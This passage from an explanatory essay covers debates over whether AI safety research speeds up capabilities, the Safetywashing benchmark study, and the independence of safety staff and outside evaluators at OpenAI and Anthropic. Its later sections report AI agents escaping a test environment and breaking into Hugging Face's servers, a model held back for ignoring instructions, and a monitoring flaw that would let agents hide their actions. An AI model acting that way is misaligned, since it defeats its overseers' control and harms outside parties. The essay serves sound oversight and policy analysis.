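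Christiano replied that other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation with the public, whereas earlier models were mainly for software developers. It was also easy to use, and most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He expected that a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

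The two sides had little evidence to settle this. OpenAI had trained one released model, text-davinci-002, to imitate the outputs people rated highest, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them on similar tasks. One commenter found ChatGPT much better at conversation than text-davinci-002, but others noted that OpenAI might have changed more than the last stage of training. People also disagreed about the term RLHF, which some would apply to training on highly rated outputs.

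The critic's other evidence was Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft released in Bing and that soon became notorious for its hostile behavior. He believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he considered it unfit to sell. But he was relying on someone else's guess about the training, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the imitation training badly. InstructGPT is better evidence because its team controlled the comparison. A 73 percent preference over imitation alone suggests that Christiano was too quick to treat the two methods as nearly equal, though nobody knows how such a preference translates into sales.

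Their disagreement turned out to be smaller than it had looked once they put numbers on it. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2–5 percent. Christiano thought such an increase might bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as people across most tasks, forward by a week or two. He guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly to AGI and feared a race among more companies. Both guesses are about ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was responsible for only part of its effect.

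Christiano conceded that he had expected follow-up methods such as debate to start giving interesting results with a medium-sized version of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers might therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something that suited smaller models. The early start was a large part of the benefit that was supposed to justify speeding up capabilities, and they couldn't make full use of it for several years. This concession may weaken his case more than the argument about billions of dollars does. Christiano also thinks the strongest argument that safety researchers did harm is that they helped train large language models in the first place, which had little to do with RLHF.

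### When others would have found it anyway

Another commenter thought Christiano's defense contradicted itself, arguing that his work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently matters a lot, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit.

The following example is invented, but it shows when each of them is right. Suppose that developers will be able to build a dangerous system in 108 months, and that adequate safety methods for it will be ready in 120 months. For 12 months, the world will be exposed to a danger that nobody can handle. Now a researcher finds a result that brings adequate safety forward by *a* months and the dangerous system forward by *b* months. The exposed period becomes

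(120 − *a*) − (108 − *b*) = 12 − (*a* − *b*) months.

The result helps if *a* is greater than *b* and harms if it is smaller. Result A, with *a* = 6 and *b* = 1, shortens the exposed period from 12 months to 7. Result B, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, lengthens it to 15.

Suppose someone else would have found the same result *k* months later. Assume this delay would push back each date by *k* months, but never by more than the result saves. The researcher then deserves credit for the smaller of *a* and *k* months on the safety side, and blame for the smaller of *b* and *k* months on the capability side.

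| Change in the exposed period | Nobody else would find it | Others find it 3 months later | Others find it 1 month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A (*a* = 6, *b* = 1) | 5 months shorter | 2 months shorter | No change |
| Result B (*a* = 2, *b* = 5) | 3 months longer | 1 month longer | No change |

If others are close behind, neither result makes a difference, as Christiano's opponent said. With a longer head start, Result A does some good and Result B does some harm, so Christiano is right that timing matters. But an argument that reduces a project's blame for speeding up capabilities, such as that others would soon have done the same work, usually reduces its credit for safety as well.

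The exception is when others would have found only one of a result's uses. Suppose competitors would have discovered the commercial use of Result B one month later, but nobody would have found its safety use. The researcher has brought safety forward by two months and the dangerous system forward by only one, so Result B now shortens the exposed period by a month. Christiano makes a similar point about RLHF. He thought it was good to steer people early toward a clean, flexible method instead of a cruder one that gave them no way to change what the model was rewarded for.

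The outcome also depends on the starting dates. If adequate safety methods were due ten months before the dangerous system, they would still arrive seven months before it even under Result B. Safety may also not become adequate on a single date. If each improvement makes a disaster a little less likely, partial progress has value even when the dangerous system comes first. But partial progress can do harm if safety is closer to all or nothing. For example, a company may refuse to release a model that fails visibly once in a hundred uses. If safety researchers reduce the failures to one in a million, the company may release the model, and one of the remaining failures could be catastrophic.

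Nobody can measure *a* and *b* for a real project. The estimates for ChatGPT differed by a factor of two to sixteen, and they covered only the capability side. The example is more useful for checking whether an argument is consistent than for deciding which projects to fund.

### Do safety benchmarks measure capability?

RLHF is one technique, and it may not be typical. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined safety research more broadly through its benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. It tested whether a high score on a safety benchmark indicates a safer model or just a more capable one. If capability explains the score, a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

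They first needed a single number for each model's general capability. They took 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They adjusted the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of the 12 benchmarks on which the models differed most. If *z*ⱼ is a model's adjusted score on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, the model's capability score is

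*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂.

This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' benchmark scores, because a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the rest. Llama-3 70B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.58, while a very small model from the Qwen series scored −7.56.

They then ran the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For each benchmark, they ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 100 percent if the two orders are identical, −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other, and about zero if they are unrelated. As a check, they repeated the calculation for the 21 models whose training compute they could estimate, using compute in place of the capability score.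 Most of the results were similar.

To decide what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues compared the capability benchmarks with each other and found an average correlation of 67.5 percent. They also cite the 81.5 percent correlation between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. They called correlations below 40 percent low.

| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
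|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Recognizing what is ethical | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Answering questions that are hard for people to check | GPQA | 78% |
| | QuALITY | 89% |
| Coping with text written or altered to fool older models | ANLI | 82% |
| | AdvGLUE | 66% |
| Treating social groups alike | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
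| | CrowS-Pairs | 29% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) | Three kinds of attack | −28% to −43% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP, three subjects | −81% to −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. These benchmarks include MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure roughly what OpenAI's contractors measured when they compared InstructGPT with GPT-3. More capable models were also more likely to give users the answers they wanted to hear and to contain knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. So an increase in capability can raise many safety scores and still make the world less safe.

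Small differences in what a benchmark tests can change whether its scores rise with capability. Scores rise on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognize wrong behavior, but fall slightly on MACHIAVELLI, which tests what the model does when a game rewards wrong behavior. Ren and colleagues warn against assuming, without measuring each new benchmark, that knowledge improves with capability and behavior doesn't. They found plausible arguments for and against most areas of safety research, and thought these arguments predicted poorly how benchmark scores correlate with capability.

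Their clearest case is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, for which lower is better. Suppose one model is 60 percent confident in every answer and right 60 percent of the time, while another is 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) and 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1), because the Brier score adds a second quantity to the calibration error. The second model therefore looks better calibrated, although it is only more accurate. Among chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy, while a measure of the calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1 percent.

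The study shows that more capable models score higher on many safety benchmarks, not that safety research speeds up capabilities. But these benchmarks can give safety researchers an incentive to improve capabilities. If a researcher needs a higher score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, any method that makes the model better at science will work. Ren and colleagues believe this has happened in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. They say researchers increasingly use the term for work that improves performance in mathematics.

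A correlation across 26 models is also weak evidence about a single experiment. If a team changes how it trains one model, and the model's TruthfulQA score rises while its capability scores stay the same, capability can't explain the gain. InstructGPT's improvement on TruthfulQA was closer to this kind, because the team compared it with GPT-3 models of the same size. Ren and colleagues accept that such comparisons can work, but they don't expect researchers to keep to them once a benchmark becomes popular. Google DeepMind, for instance, has reported scores on one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison. Those scores had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability.

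The correlation also doesn't show what causes it. The richest developers may both train the most capable models and spend the most on safety training, which would make the two scores rise together even if neither affected the other. Several of the 26 models also come from the same families, so they are not 26 independent cases. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good. Random scores, for example, would have a correlation near zero.

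"Safetywashing" goes too far when it concludes that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for research. Alignment theorists worry about problems such as a model deceiving the people who supervise it, and a vote on which chatbot gave the better answer doesn't test for that. The high correlations between alignment benchmarks and general capabilities are good evidence that these benchmarks measure alignment poorly, but much weaker evidence that alignment is just another name for capability.

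The figures also describe only models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations can change as developers adopt new training methods. Ren and colleagues suspect that this had already happened with ANLI, whose questions were chosen to fool earlier language models. ANLI may once have measured something distinct from general capability, but by 2024 general capability largely determined a model's score. The team recommends that researchers report the correlation for every new safety benchmark and recheck it regularly, which takes little effort and would show which figures still hold.

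The study left out interpretability because the area had no well-established benchmarks, but interpretability research could plausibly speed up capabilities too. An engineer who knows about the mechanism that Anthropic's researchers found behind in-context learning might try to design a network that develops that mechanism sooner or uses it better. Whether anyone gains much capability this way depends on whether understanding a model helps more than making it larger, and a high correlation between scores and training compute is not evidence either way.

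### Avoiding externalities and keeping secrets

Safety researchers can respond by choosing different projects or by publishing less. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks, who later co-wrote *Safetywashing*, and Thomas Woodside proposed a rule for choosing projects. They want safety researchers to avoid work that improves general capabilities, such as reasoning, planning or efficiency, and to show with measurements that a new method improves safety more than the usual progress in capability would. They don't object to better performance on a narrow task such as climate modeling.

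For example, a more accurate image classifier is usually also better at detecting when a picture is unlike anything in its training data. A researcher who improves detection by raising accuracy has only moved along this existing trend. Under the rule, she should look for a method that detects such pictures better at the same level of accuracy. Hendrycks and Woodside think there are plenty of such projects, including most work on resistance to adversarial examples. They allow for exceptions if progress on safety ever becomes impossible without some gain in capability.

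The rule's main drawback is that it discourages some valuable research. Hendrycks and Woodside are wary of training models on human preferences because people prefer smarter models, so a strict reading of the rule would have ruled out RLHF. Christiano objects that a safety community that avoided everything useful would have little experience making ideas work in practice and would struggle to put its own methods into real systems. Researchers would also have had no working version of RLHF to examine for failures. Christiano's objection has some merit, but he admits that the follow-up methods needed much larger models, which suggests that starting early isn't always worthwhile.

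The rule also does little about safety research's effect on deployment and investment. A bank may buy a chatbot because a filter stops it from insulting customers, even if the filter leaves every capability score unchanged. Hendrycks and Woodside recognize that safer products are easier to sell, but they consider the effect very small compared with that of direct capabilities work. They are probably right about most filters. The dispute over ChatGPT is about whether the effect of RLHF was also that small, which can't be determined from a benchmark.

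MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI was trying to make confused ideas about intelligent systems precise, such as what it means to aim a system at a goal. It couldn't tell in advance whether success would also help people build more capable systems.

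MIRI explained the uncertainty by comparing its ideas to interval arithmetic and probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer calculates an upper and a lower limit for each result, so the user knows how large the error might be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventor should publish it as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognize a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be like probability theory, publishing them might speed up capability research years later. The risk would be smaller if AGI was already close, because a new theory would have little time to influence how people built it, but MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was.

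A more immediate reason was that MIRI's researchers had noticed they avoided promising ideas when they hadn't yet considered whether sharing them would be safe. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared. The policy let them postpone the safety question until they wanted to publish. MIRI also thought its half-finished ideas would be little use to outsiders, and it wanted to spend its time on new research instead of explanations.

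In terms of the timing example, secrecy lowers both *a* and *b*. Suppose that publishing a result would bring safety forward by six months and the dangerous system forward by eight, while keeping it secret would bring safety forward by two months and not affect the dangerous system. Secrecy then turns a loss of two months into a gain of two. If publishing would bring the dangerous system forward by only one month, secrecy reduces a gain of five months to a gain of two. MIRI was uncertain which case it was in and decided to be cautious.

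MIRI expected the policy to disappoint or inconvenience many people who were interested in the field. The policy also kept outsiders from correcting mistakes in work they never saw, which matters if Bostrom is right that people easily deceive themselves about the safety of their own projects. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported limited progress in the research directions begun in 2017. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, said that they had "largely failed", according to *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since ambitious theoretical research often fails when it is done openly too. But secrecy made it harder for others to learn from the failure or continue the work.

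A less drastic policy is to decide separately for each area of research. Bucknall and colleagues do this for cooperation between rival countries. They compare four areas of safety research by how much cooperation might advance capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons may involve national secrets, even if they don't advance capabilities. They consider shared protocols and methods for verifying facts about AI systems particularly suitable for cooperation. A safety team at a company could sort its results in the same way, publishing those that help others check a model's safety and holding back those that would mainly help a competitor train a better one.

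## Do safety researchers keep their independence inside AI companies?

A safety team can decide which of its results to publish only if its employer lets it. The employer also pays the researchers, gives them compute and decides whether to release the models that worry them. A safety researcher at a company is independent to the extent that she can choose her own problems, get the resources to study them, tell outsiders what she finds and delay the release of a model she considers unsafe.

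A company can set up a separate safety team with its own budget, spread safety staff through the teams that build its models, or give outsiders access to its systems, and OpenAI has tried all three.

| | Separate safety team | Safety staff in the teams that build models | Outsiders with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets priorities? | The team's leaders, within the budget that executives allow | The managers of those teams, who also have launches to meet | The outside group, within a scope it agrees with the company |
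| Who decides what to publish? | The company | The company | Depends on the contract |
| Who can stop a release? | Executives or the board | Executives or the board | Executives or the board, though outsiders may be able to warn the public |
| How does it tend to fail? | Executives starve the team of resources or close it | Deadlines crowd out slower work | The company limits what outsiders can see, ask or publish |

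A board committee at OpenAI can delay a release until the model meets certain safety criteria, according to Tweakers' Dutch news report *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. A researcher who wants to stop a release has to persuade a committee like this one, and may need a lot of compute to collect the evidence.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. The team was to find ways of controlling future AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined, which OpenAI admitted it didn't know how to do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work.

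Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that nobody told the team how to calculate this amount. One of his sources said it could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. The words "to date" also tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and gave the team 5 units a year. If the company was using 500 units a year by 2026, the team would get 1 percent, and OpenAI would still be keeping its promise.

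Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Researchers can ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. In December 2023, the team still published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

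The team also lost its main advocate, Sutskever. In November 2023, he voted with other members of OpenAI's board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about compute. Most thought the compute shortage got worse after this, though one said it had existed from the start.

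OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI then closed the team and moved its about 25 remaining members to other work in the company.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike said much the same under his own name. OpenAI closed the team after less than one year, so the team could never have received the rest of the promised compute. That weakens a possible defense of OpenAI, that it had not yet broken its promise if most of the compute was due in the fourth year.

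OpenAI presented the closure as integration, with safety work continuing across its research instead of in one group. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities." There is a good case for integration when the aim is to make current models safer, but Superalignment was studying systems that did not exist yet. Altman and Brockman wanted more testing of models under development and less theory about making future models safe, so the closure also changed what OpenAI studied.

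In August 2024, Altman repeated the 20 percent pledge, this time for safety measures in general, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This version is much easier to keep. A company can count the training that stops a chatbot from insulting customers as a safety measure, but it could hardly have called that research on controlling superhuman systems. (How much compute companies now give to safety is a separate question, with its own problems of definition.)

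That month, Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left OpenAI, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Schulman went to Anthropic, so his departure was not necessarily a loss to safety research.

### Safety staff in the teams that build models

Other companies broke up central teams before OpenAI did. In 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team but kept a central office for responsible AI policy. Meta dissolved its Responsible AI team the same year and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Both companies said they remained committed to the work.

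By April 2025, OpenAI had divided up another safety team, Preparedness, which it had set up in 2023 to track catastrophic risks such as models that help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the team had just lost its leader for the second time in a year. A company spokesperson said several teams now shared the work, and that all safety governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose leaders serve one-year terms. OpenAI said the one-year terms would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. They may also be too short for any leader to gain the kind of influence that Sutskever had.

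Safety staff who work close to a launch can see a model early and fix small problems without asking for a separate budget. But their time depends on the launch schedule. David Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, resigned over this pace of work in autumn 2026. In his three and a half years at the company, he had led the drafting of its current rules for handling dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches.

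In an essay for The Atlantic that October, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* explains that he objected to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. In passages quoted in the AI newsletter thezvi, he said that, as far as he knew, he had never had a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also thought alignment needed new science, which better procedures alone could not supply.

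Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for a different culture, but the speed of work made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. His complaint differs from that of Leike, whose team lacked compute for long-term research. Robinson had an important role in every launch but still didn't think he could change how the company handled them.

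OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had recently canceled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding that it frequently ignored instructions. But Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct." He thought safety practices that had been good enough for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. His agreement makes it harder to dismiss the criticism as one unhappy employee's view, and shows that someone at OpenAI could voice it in public.

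### Who may talk to outsiders?

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticized the company or mentioned the agreement that forbade criticism. OpenAI removed this provision after journalists reported on it. Sam Altman, the company's CEO, said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the team, for allegedly leaking information (Silicon, *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, considers his claim credible.

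A larger dispute followed in 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous behavior, investigate. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's main technical contact.

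METR's report alarmed people inside the industry as well as the public. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned days after reading it. He accused the leading companies, including Anthropic, of "gaming with our lives" by racing to build ever more powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. The three had warned OpenAI about new model designs. Many recent models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer, and people can read it for signs of misbehavior. Some proposed designs would let a model do more of its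 reasoning internally, where nobody could read it.

In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal asking companies to agree not to build such models. Balesni says he removed company secrets from it before sharing it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that OpenAI had authorized him to talk to Greenblatt. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", though he shared the worry about a race toward models that people can't monitor.

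OpenAI then looked for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later, the company dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing any outside OpenAI.

Korbak wrote on October 8 that OpenAI had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job" in the post, which is reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported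 it immediately. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and also cited "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said they generally keep employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the email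 was not itself the problem.

Outsiders can't check either account. OpenAI may have evidence it can't properly publish, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. In OpenAI's favor, the company did not dismiss Korbak when he posted on September 11 that he was unhappy with much of what it did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But by October he had also argued internally that METR might not get enough access.

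The dismissals can make other employees more cautious, whatever the reason for them. If employees don't know what Korbak did wrong, they can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, and the easiest solution is to have fewer of them. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". They asked OpenAI to clearly explain how staff may work with outside safety organizations. The company said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but employees would learn more from written rules than from that statement.

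These cases are weak evidence about safety researchers in general. Someone who resigns in protest has more reason to write an essay than someone content with their job. Current employees also say less in public. When the research group Palisade released interviews with AI company staff about the risk of extinction, thezvi observed that such interviews tend to come from former employees because companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current ones from talking. A lack of public complaints at a company therefore doesn't show that its researchers are independent.

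Most of the detailed cases come from OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about other developers. Anthropic has had fewer public disputes, though Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril." He wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

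Resignation counts also leave out worried employees who stay. Before her dismissal, Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. She guessed that they made up 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier developers. Even if her guess is several times too high, far more employees share these concerns than have resigned over them.

### Does in-house safety work mainly make companies look safe?

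Some critics think conscientious people should not take safety jobs at AI companies at all. They argue that nobody can make general-purpose AI systems safe at the speed companies now build them, so a safety team adds almost nothing to actual safety. In their view, the team still makes the systems seem safer, because regulators, customers and investors hear that serious researchers are working on the problem. People who believe a company has the danger under control are less likely to restrict it, and the critics think only restrictions would help. They conclude that a safety researcher who joins the company would do more harm than good.

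The Superalignment pledge supports part of this argument. OpenAI got the publicity as soon as it made the pledge, while the researchers spent the following months asking for compute. A company can benefit from a commitment it never carries out, at least until someone reveals the failure.

If the premise is true, the conclusion is hard to avoid. Defenders of in-house work think the premise is too pessimistic. They don't expect today's methods to control arbitrarily powerful systems, but the methods may only have to work for the next few generations, which might then do much of the safety research needed for their successors. Critics answer that nobody has given a general argument that this will work, and that there may be fundamental limits to controlling such systems. Neither side can prove its case, so the argument should persuade only people who are already very pessimistic about safety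 research.

Even very pessimistic people can doubt that a better safety team makes a company look much safer, because few regulators or investors can tell an excellent team from a mediocre one. If a company's 20 best safety researchers quietly left and it replaced them with less able or less worried people, it would look about as safe as before but would be less likely to notice a serious problem. The departures would make the company look less safe only if the researchers publicly explained why they had left.

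Coxon's resignation shows that such an explanation can have a large effect. Within days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed slowing the pace of frontier research, and members of Congress were asking for meetings about the danger. But the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed people, and Coxon had worked at both companies. A researcher who had refused to join either would probably have received less attention.

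In-house researchers can also make their company look less safe. Korbak's work with METR helped produce the report that alarmed the country. Robinson led the writing of the safety report on GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi considers that report full of warnings for anyone who reads it carefully. Neither researcher still works at OpenAI, however.

There is also evidence that safety staff change the models people use. OpenAI's alignment team made InstructGPT less likely than GPT-3 to make up information. Critics can reply that companies would fix visible faults anyway because customers dislike them. That is a fair objection for InstructGPT but a weaker one for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to sell and then held back.

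Defenders also think safety researchers who work beside a model's builders learn sooner what is coming and can plan better. When these researchers report troubling behavior in a system, colleagues who already know them may take it more seriously. Critics expect a company in fierce competition to use whatever it learns for profit. Robinson's experience supports the critics here, since years of close work with the people launching models did not convince him that he could change the culture.

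The perceived safety argument is stronger against advertising safety than against doing safety research. A researcher who finds it partly convincing could stay and ask her employer to publish how much compute it promised her team and how much it delivered. That would make it harder for the company to take credit for safety work it hasn't supported.

### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators have tested frontier models for years, but companies have usually given them limited access, information and time. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with roughly an employee's access to a developer's systems. She can see how the company trains and monitors its models, instead of testing only the finished product. She also doesn't depend on the company for her salary.

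METR moved toward this arrangement in stages. In 2025, it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work. Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR then ran a pilot with several companies in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the publication, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers could not have known whether a company had dropped out because it disliked what METR found.

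In a pilot from July 21 to August 11, 2026, OpenAI let one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, using OpenAI's computers on its premises. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this.

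In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators in the company with the same access as an employee, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, roughly as its own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a removal.

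CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators, of which METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has this level of access for its review of Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of removals as METR.

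Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently at the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The access is similar, but bank inspectors have more power, because a bank can't choose its regulator or end the inspection, whereas Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the company, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it. This removes a financial conflict of interest, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back still has a reason to avoid offending the company.

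Anthropic does not share customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture with METR. Withholding architecture matters most, because it can determine whether a model reasons in text that people can read. The dismissed OpenAI researchers were worried about this. An evaluator can test whether a finished model's written reasoning matches its behavior, but may not learn that the company is planning a model with little written reasoning until the company has built it.

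OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will use interpretability to examine models during training.

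thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo's terms show what OpenAI agreed to and what it held back. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will name the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

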